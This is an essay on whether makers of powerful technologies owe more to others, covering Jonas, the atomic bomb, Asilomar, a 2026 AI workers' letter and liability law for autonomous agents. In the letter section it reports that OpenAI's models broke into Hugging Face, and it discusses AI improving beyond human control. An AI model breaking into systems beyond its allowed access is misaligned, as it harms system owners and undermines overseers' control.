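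Airlines needed a limit on their liability in 1929, when they were small and insurers knew little about flying. By 1999 they could buy enough insurance to accept unlimited liability to passengers, and the industry continued to grow. An airline crash is easier to insure than a nuclear meltdown because crashes happen often enough for insurers to price the risk, and the number of seats limits most of the claims. Nuclear plant owners have had nearly seventy years to become as insurable as airlines, but private insurers still cover only $500 million for each site. After inflation, that is less than the $560 million that insurers and the government together promised in 1957.

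## Do the makers of a more powerful tool owe more to others?

Insurance pools and liability caps determine who pays after a reactor accident, but they don't settle the moral question of what the people who built the reactor owed to everyone it might harm, including later generations.

The best-known argument that greater power brings greater duties comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. He made much of it in a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, before publishing *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

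### Jonas's argument

Jonas began by claiming that older moral rules, such as "love thy neighbour", concerned people who were alive at the same time and had some contact with each other. Actions, he said, mostly had nearby, short-lived effects. A fisherman, for example, could cheat his customers but had no means of emptying the sea. Nobody blamed a person for the distant, unintended results of a well-meant and well-considered act, and people didn't need scientific knowledge to be good.

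Jonas argues that modern technology changed this. Its effects can spread across the planet and last for generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a world that earlier machines have altered and has little relevant experience to draw on.

He then argued that if people can now harm distant strangers and later generations, their duties must extend just as far. He proposed a new rule: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He meant it for public policy more than private conduct, because only people acting together have this much power.

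The rule requires people to find out what their technology will do. But people can build technology whose effects they cannot predict, and Jonas held that this ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

When forecasts conflicted, Jonas gave serious warnings of ruin more weight in the book than promises of gain. Suppose a new technology has a 99.9 per cent chance of making everyone twice as well off and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who judges bets by their average outcome would accept this one, even if they thought extinction was a hundred times worse than the gain is good, but Jonas would refuse it. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, and he recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people discover what they must protect by imagining its loss.

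Jonas gave several reasons for this. A large, untested change has many more ways to go wrong than to go right, and a technology becomes harder to stop once people depend on it. He also argued that a gambler may risk his own money but not everybody else's. He did allow a statesman to gamble a nation's future to escape a supreme evil, but never to win a supreme good. He thought technology mostly offered improvement rather than escape from such an evil, so its makers could not use this exception.

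The weakest step is from power to duty. Jonas admitted that people who would sacrifice humanity's future for their own happiness do not contradict themselves, so logic alone can't refute them. In the lecture he said he could not find a foundation for this duty. The book's answer starts from a helpless newborn baby whom an adult can keep alive. Jonas thought anyone who looks at the baby can see that the adult has a duty to care for it, and he took this as the model for all responsibility. A reader may agree about the baby and still doubt that people who may never exist have a similar claim on us.

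Jonas needs his more controversial premises only for the absolute ban on gambling with humanity's survival. The milder conclusion, that makers of more powerful tools owe more to others, needs only ordinary morality. Ordinary morality forbids people to put others in serious danger without a good reason, and the reason must be better if the danger is worse or more people face it.

### Scientists and the bomb

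Some of the people who built the atomic bomb reached a similar view decades before Jonas. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but no longer could, because nuclear power was "fraught with infinitely greater dangers" than any earlier invention.

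The Franck Report urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed that the government first demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then seek international control, perhaps by rationing uranium. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that keeping the science secret would not help for long, since other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. Military censors altered the report, for instance by changing "a million times more destructive" than a rocket to "a thousand times".

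Five days later four senior scientists on the project, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the government the opposite advice. In *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand. They also said scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

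The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, almost exactly when Franck's committee had predicted.

Both groups of scientists believed that they owed a great deal to other people, but this did not settle what they should do about the bomb. Franck's committee gave more weight to the victims of a future arms race, while Oppenheimer's panel stressed the soldiers who would die if the war continued. Jonas's preference for the worse forecast seems to support the committee. But the panel reported that some advocates of military use expected it to improve the chances of preventing war, and said its own view was closer to theirs.

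Ten years later the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a public warning, which Albert Einstein signed a few days before he died. Nine other scientists also signed it. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It also called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet.

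The scientists did meet in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences that followed let Soviet and Western experts talk privately and contributed to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Governments largely ignored the main appeal. The world had fewer than 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

### Engineers and biologists

Engineers wrote their duty to the public into professional codes. In 1912 the code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made protecting the client's or employer's interests an engineer's first obligation. By the late 1970s several major American engineering societies had adopted a clause requiring members to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". Under such a code, an engineer should refuse to approve a dangerous design and warn somebody in authority if a manager overrules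 that refusal.

Engineers who followed this advice risked their jobs. Three engineers working on San Francisco's new automated railway lost theirs in 1972 after they took their worries about the train-control system to members of its board. That October, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and injured several people. The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers argued in court that an engineer's contract includes a duty to protect the public. The parties settled before a judge ruled on that argument.

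State licensing boards have more power. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design. But most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence, and hardly any programmers have one.

Biologists went further than the physicists or the engineers, because they stopped work before anyone was hurt. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, though nobody knew whether this could happen. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

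In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The least risky experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. Lawyers at the meeting also warned them that an accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits, which reportedly helped to focus their attention.

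In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. This is probably the clearest case of a technology's makers successfully restraining themselves, but the conditions were unusually favourable. There were few laboratories, most depended on public grants, and the researchers would have been the first to fall ill. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

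### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter released on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

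The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace the development of automated AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want a neutral way to verify that everyone has slowed down, because none can slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

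Everything else is voluntary. The signatories do not promise to slow down, refuse any work or publish anything. The letter sets no level of danger at which a slowdown should begin and proposes no penalty for a company that carries on. The signatories do not ask any company to change its pace now, whereas Berg's group stopped its own experiments while it waited for rules.

The signatures are also a limited guide to opinion inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggesting that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

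Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was too mild. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. He may be right, but the vague wording that attracted signatures also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has done what the letter asks.

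### Unforeseen uses, willing rivals and vague duties

Inventors often say they can't foresee how people will use their inventions. Sometimes this is a good excuse. Thomas Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and scientists did not discover that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer until 1974. It would be unfair to blame him for the damage.

But makers can no longer plead ignorance once there is evidence of danger. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, said in 1975 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, yet it did not announce a phase-out until 1988. The makers of the atomic bomb could never plead ignorance, because they knew what the bomb was for. Berg's group did not know whether its experiments were dangerous, and paused them to find out. Makers can therefore owe people an effort to discover a tool's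 dangers, even if nobody could fairly blame them for failing to predict a particular accident.

Another defence is that somebody else would have built the tool anyway. This argument was powerful in the Manhattan Project. Franck and colleagues wrote that the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly was the fear that Germany would build one and use it without scruple. In effect, they claimed Jonas's exception for escaping a supreme evil. The fear was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

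A correct prediction that somebody else would act does not excuse everything. A burglar can't defend himself by showing that another burglar was waiting outside. Still, the prediction matters if the first maker would be more careful than the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends building AI partly on this ground, arguing that the risk depends on how developers build AI and that a careful company can lead others to copy its safeguards.

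Whether this works depends on whether the careful company replaces a careless one or joins it. Suppose a careless company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 2 per cent chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls from 5 to 2 per cent. If both build AI and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 6.9 per cent. The careful company would then make the world safer only if it also cut its rival's risk to about 3 per cent or less.

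Amodei believes Anthropic has had this kind of influence. He says other companies take more interest in a safety practice when they lose recruits because of it. He concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. He runs Anthropic, so his impression can't settle the matter.

Competition may also change what the duty requires. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. A company can't slow the race by itself, but it can help to arrange an agreement that would. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to start arranging one. The companies can do only part of this themselves, because rivals who agree to slow down may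 break competition law.

The last objection is that a duty to all future people is too vague to guide anyone. Telling an engineer to preserve humanity doesn't help her decide whether to release a program. Stopping research might also prevent a disaster or delay the cure for the next pandemic, and Jonas's rule gives no clear answer if both choices could end in catastrophe. The problem of many hands makes this worse, because each of a thousand employees can assume the duty belongs to someone else.

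This is a fair criticism of Jonas's rule as he stated it, and his remark that he meant it for public policy only moves the difficulty to governments. But the biologists at Asilomar turned an equally broad worry into instructions about laboratories and bacteria. They could do this because they had a list of specific experiments and thought they could estimate the danger of each. AI companies can do something similar for dangers they can test for, such as a model's ability to break into a computer. They will find it much harder for dangers that no test yet measures.

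### Duty without enforcement

A duty can exist even if nobody enforces it. A swimmer who can easily save a drowning child ought to do so, even if the law would not punish her for walking away. But accountability in Bovens's sense needs somebody who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Franck's committee accepted a duty to humanity, but no court or parliament could have made its members answer for neglecting it. After 1976, however, a biologist who broke the rules on recombinant DNA could lose public funding. The National Institutes of Health withdrew some of Martin Cline's grants after he tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980.

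Jonas saw that later generations were in the worst position. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote, and by the time future people can complain, those who harmed them will be dead. His argument may show what makers owe these people, but it can't provide anyone to enforce that obligation.

Someone can also accept the larger duty but oppose a law to enforce it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, he argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules while small ones could not. He objects to the law's effect on competition,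 and that objection would still apply if every developer had the duties Amodei describes.

The same article reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject. The companies do have an accord, which they signed at the White House in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, they are to hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by missing either deadline.

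## How has the law treated things that act on their own?

There are precedents for deciding who should answer for AI agents, because animals and employees also act without a human command at each step. A guard dog can bite a visitor while its owner is asleep, and an employee makes hundreds of choices a week that the employer never hears about. Courts worked out who pays in both cases long before computers existed, and they chose different rules for each. Since the 1980s they have also dealt with computer programs that did damage while nobody was operating them.

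### Animals

Under Roman law, the owner of an animal that did harm could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. This capped the owner's liability at the animal's value.

English law had no such cap, but it distinguished between wild and domestic animals. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable if it injures someone, even if that tiger has always been gentle. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant called Bullu, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow. The circus still had to pay, because elephants in general are dangerous.

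Under the traditional rule, the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog had a dangerous tendency. If a dog with a good record bites a postman, its owner owes nothing unless she was careless. If the dog bites someone else a month later, she must pay even if it broke a chain that anyone would have thought strong enough. An owner who has seen her dog lunge at visitors already knows enough to be strictly liable, so it is slightly wrong to say, as lawyers sometimes do, that every dog gets one free bite. Many American states now make owners strictly liable even for the first bite.

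One reason for the difference is that anyone who buys a tiger knows that tigers can kill, whereas the owner of an unusually vicious dog has to learn from its behaviour that it is dangerous. Another reason is fairness between neighbours. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that strict liability suits people who impose risks on others that those others do not impose in return. In a village where most households keep dogs, neighbours expose one another to about the same risk. A villager who keeps a tiger exposes his neighbours to a danger that none of them poses to him.

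An animal's legal category can change even when its behaviour does not. In 1940 the English Court of Appeal held that a camel was a domestic animal, because people keep camels in many countries and hardly any live wild. A zoo visitor bitten by a camel therefore could not rely on strict liability. The Animals Act 1971 made camels dangerous animals in English law by changing the test to whether people commonly domesticate the species in the British Isles.

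The rules for animals also influenced the law on machines and reservoirs. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, Justice Blackburn started from the old rule that a farmer must pay for the crops his escaped cattle eat, and extended it to escaping water. Some scholars now want to extend the rule for wild animals to the most capable AI systems.

### Employees

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) gives the usual reasons. It is fair for people who entrust risky work to others to pay for the resulting harm, and they can usually pay or insure more easily than the worker can. Liability also encourages them to choose, train and supervise workers carefully.

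An employer can't escape liability just by forbidding the harmful act. The London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct rival buses, but one driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus and damaged it. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, even though he did it badly.

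A master is not liable for a servant who is on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court applied this limit to a data leak. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him access to the data, but the court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

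Lior argues that this limit disappears for AI. She says an AI agent exists only to carry out the tasks its creators built into it, so it has no frolics, and the people behind it should answer for everything it does. Her description fits a chess program better than a general-purpose agent, which can do things that nobody wanted and that have little to do with its task. Her conclusion may still be right, because an AI agent has no private life, and the limit stops employers from having to pay for their employees' private quarrels.

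A more serious difficulty is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the employer. The victim must normally show that the employee was careless, but a program owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't breach one. A court could ask whether a careful human would have done what the program did. It could also drop the need to show carelessness, but this would make the employer strictly liable, a harsher rule than employers face for human employees.

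The court would also have to decide who the employer is. Lior would choose whoever has the most power to direct and monitor the system. She expects this to be the developer at first and increasingly the user as AI agents become common. If several people share control, she would let the victim claim the full amount from any of them. This would help victims, but companies would find it hard to know in advance whether they needed insurance.

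### Independent contractors

Someone who hires an independent contractor normally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. In *Quarman v. Burnett* (1840), two elderly ladies owned a carriage but hired the horses and driver from a stable. The driver left the horses unattended, and they bolted and injured a man. The court held that the ladies weren't liable because the driver worked for the stable, even though he wore their livery.

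The usual justification is that the hirer doesn't control the work. A householder can't tell an electrician how to wire the house, for example. The electrician also runs a business that can buy insurance and include the premium in its prices. But the rule gives people who need dangerous work done a reason to hire a cheap contractor with no assets, because if something goes wrong, the contractor can't pay the damages and the hirer isn't liable.

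Courts have limited the exception. A hirer who carelessly chooses an incompetent contractor is liable for that choice. English and American courts also hold hirers responsible for some especially dangerous work even when a contractor does it. In a 1934 English case, a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers ignited magnesium powder to light the scene and set fire to the curtains. The company had to pay for the damage even though it had not been careless itself.

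Justice Traynor, who had made American manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, took a similar approach to car brakes in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A woman's brakes failed about three months after a mechanic had carelessly overhauled them, and she hit another car. She'd had no reason to suspect a fault. Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for every brake failure, but he held that a car owner can't transfer the duty to maintain the brakes to a mechanic, so she was liable for the mechanic's negligence.

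The more dangerous the work, the harder it is to avoid liability by getting someone else to do it. Danger often did not matter in this way in the history of railways and motor buses.

### Agents who appoint sub-agents

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, such as an estate agent or a lawyer. That other person is called the principal. An agent normally may not pass the job to someone else without the principal's permission, because the principal chose that agent.

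Suppose a homeowner lets her estate agent bring in a freelancer to help sell her house, and the freelancer carelessly loses her a good offer. If the freelancer is the estate agent's sub-agent, the estate agent is liable to her for the mistake and can then claim compensation from the freelancer. If the estate agent only recruited the freelancer on her behalf, the freelancer is her own agent, and she must claim compensation from the freelancer herself unless the estate agent chose carelessly.

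A sub-agent may also owe duties to the original principal. In *De Bussche v. Alt* (1878), a shipowner asked a firm in China to sell his ship for at least $90,000. With his consent, the firm passed the job to a merchant in Japan. The merchant bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it to a Japanese prince for $160,000. An English court made him hand the profit to the shipowner, although the two had not dealt with each other directly at first.

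If an agent appoints someone without permission, that person normally cannot bind the principal, and the agent is responsible for what that person does. Whether or not the agent had permission, the principal has someone to bring a claim against.

These rules assume that every agent is a person who can owe duties and be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent that starts another is therefore not appointing a sub-agent in the legal sense, though judges could borrow parts of the rules.

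### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet to show how poor its security was. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without further instructions. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) explains how it went wrong.

Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each computer, because several copies would slow the machine down and attract attention. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had one. But Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report that they already had a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

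He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. The worm made one copy for every seven checks, so a computer that it checked 70 times would gain ten extra copies. Each copy then looked for other machines to infect, which led to more checks. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost sites from $200 to more than $53,000 each.

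Morris appealed against his conviction, arguing that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the computer crime statute required intent only for the unauthorised access. Morris had meant to get into other people's computers, so he was guilty even though he had not meant to disable them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

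Neither the worm's ability to spread without Morris nor his failure to predict its speed was a defence. But the ruling depended on his having intended the access, so it would not cover a programmer whose software broke into a computer without anyone intending it to.

Congress later divided the offence according to how blameworthy the damage was. *18 USC 1030*, as published by the Legal Information Institute, has separate provisions for sending out a program intending to do damage, causing damage recklessly, and causing damage simply as a result of a break-in. Even the mildest of these offences requires an intentional break-in.

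### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty trading program. Nobody at Knight had intended to break any rule. The SEC (2013), which regulates American financial markets, traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved some code and broke an old function that it no longer used but had left in the program. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then activated the old function. That function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

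When the market opened on 1 August, the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Most of the trades were binding, although no human had chosen them. Knight bore the loss and needed money from outside investors to survive.

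The SEC also fined Knight $12 million for failing to control its risks, rather than for losing money. Since 2010, a rule had required brokers with direct access to the market to maintain controls on the risks that access created. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in, and its procedures for testing and installing code were poor. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. Knight accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

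Knight broke the rule by connecting a program to the market without adequate safeguards, and would have broken it even if the program had worked perfectly that morning. The SEC therefore did not have to decide whether the program's behaviour was foreseeable or which employee was to blame. The rule also required one named person, the chief executive, to certify each year that the controls complied. Requiring safeguards in advance is a sensible way to regulate a fast machine, because Knight's staff had little time to understand the problem once the market had opened.

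The $12 million penalty was only about 2.6 per cent of the loss. Its small size may have mattered little here, because the firm had nearly destroyed itself. If the same program had lost other people's money, a fine of that size would have been a weak deterrent.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was sitting behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

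The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. It also found that the system's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had recently cut the employees in each car from two to one.

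Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of her death, so no civil court decided what share of the blame was Uber's.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect its reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

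One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. But a valve had stuck open, and the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for.

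Under Elish's idea, the human can still be at fault. Vasquez had one main task, and the Safety Board concluded that she had failed to do it. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber knew or should have known this when it left one person to do the job alone. It is reasonable to blame her for looking away and Uber for relying on her so heavily, but criminal law dealt only with her part.

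### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility differently for a similar death. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

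McGee had been careless. The Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. But the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, and it did not sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes.

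The claim against Tesla focused on its design choices. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) identifies two theories that the judge allowed the jury to consider. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although the manual told them not to. The other was that the car did too little to make drivers pay attention. Autopilot shut off if McGee ignored enough warnings, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. It had shut off for this reason 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the trip that ended in the crash.

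In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. A jury had cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking.

Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, with support from business groups. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that punishing a manufacturer for offering a safety feature will discourage others from doing so. It adds that a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind.

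The argument about braking is reasonable, but the brief is less convincing about where drivers could use Autopilot. The car already limited its speed on ordinary roads, so it could evidently distinguish them from motorways. A longer lockout after repeated warnings would not have needed new technology either. It is uncertain whether these changes would have saved Benavides Leon. One of the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

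Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. In September, the victims' side told the court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

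Prosecutors had to prove a crime against Vasquez as an individual, while the Florida jury could divide financial responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. Vasquez was also Uber's employee, whereas McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla was not vicariously liable for his driving. Because of these differences, the two cases do not show that courts became tougher on companies between 2018 and 2025.

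### How people divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), the computer scientist Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a human and a car share control. Participants read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each crash, a main driver controlled the car and a second driver could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

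When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever one had made it. When both made mistakes, for example when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian and the human did not correct it, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of defective automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

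The jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, which fits this pattern. But it had heard weeks of evidence rather than a short description, and McGee had overridden the speed limit himself. The $200 million in punitive damages also doesn't look lenient. The experiment may predict how the public reacts to news of a crash better than it predicts what a jury decides after a long trial.

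### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before self-driving cars became common. Under the Act, regulators can authorise a car to drive itself only if it is at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on. The user must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts, and take over if the system gives enough warning.

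A company must answer to regulators for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators can investigate the company, fine it, or withdraw its authorisation. Hiding safety information from them is a crime. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car can drive itself.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible. The victim doesn't have to show who made the mistake. Gifford predicted the same year that self-driving cars would lead to a system like this, modelled on workers' compensation. The British system is more generous than workers' compensation because it doesn't limit damages for injuries.

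The Act makes a moral crumple zone less likely, since the user can't be found guilty for the software's mistakes. However, it doesn't give this protection to people using systems like Autopilot, which require the driver's constant attention, so a British driver in McGee's position could still be prosecuted. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test it.

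### Choosing an analogy

Lawmakers have therefore made somebody answer for things even when those things act on their own. They could even hold an AI system responsible. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that legal responsibility is a human invention, so it doesn't require free will or consciousness. She adds that making an AI system responsible need not excuse the people behind it. But holding the system responsible would do little for victims unless it had money or insurance. Lior calls AI systems "inherently insolvent" because they have no money of their own.

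Choosing between the existing rules is harder. Suppose a restaurant rents a delivery robot that works without trouble for a year, then swerves and breaks a pedestrian's leg, although the restaurant has been careful. The result depends on what the court thinks the robot resembles.

| The robot is like | Who pays |
|---|---|
| A wild animal | The restaurant |
| A domestic animal | Not the restaurant, unless it knew that this robot tended to swerve |
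| An employee | The restaurant, if a careful human would not have swerved |
| An independent contractor | Not the restaurant, unless the work was especially dangerous; perhaps the company that supplied the robot |
| A defective product | The manufacturer, if the pedestrian can prove the defect |

The last rule can apply alongside any of the others, so the pedestrian might have a claim against both the restaurant and the manufacturer.

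Each analogy is partly right, so it is more useful to ask whether the reason for each rule applies to the robot than to ask which analogy fits best. A robot that moves at walking pace isn't nearly as dangerous as a tiger, which is a good argument against the first rule. The rule for dogs depends on an animal's past behaviour being a reasonable guide to its future behaviour. But the manufacturer can change the robot overnight with a software update, and the same update might make a thousand other robots swerve. After such an update, the restaurant could infer very little about the next delivery from its year without an accident.

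## Is AI just another tool?

Supporters of the "just a tool" argument see no need to decide whether a delivery robot is more like a dog or an employee. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A tool has no agency of its own, so it cannot answer for the harm it does.
2. The people who make and use a tool should therefore answer for that harm.
3. AI is a tool.
4. So the people who make and use AI should answer for the harm it does.

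The argument that AI is just another tool combines a descriptive claim, that AI has no agency of its own, with a normative claim, that humans should answer for it. The business ethicist Richard De George made the normative claim in 2003, writing that only those who "build, program, run, own, and/or manage" computers can be morally responsible for the results. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) largely defends this view.

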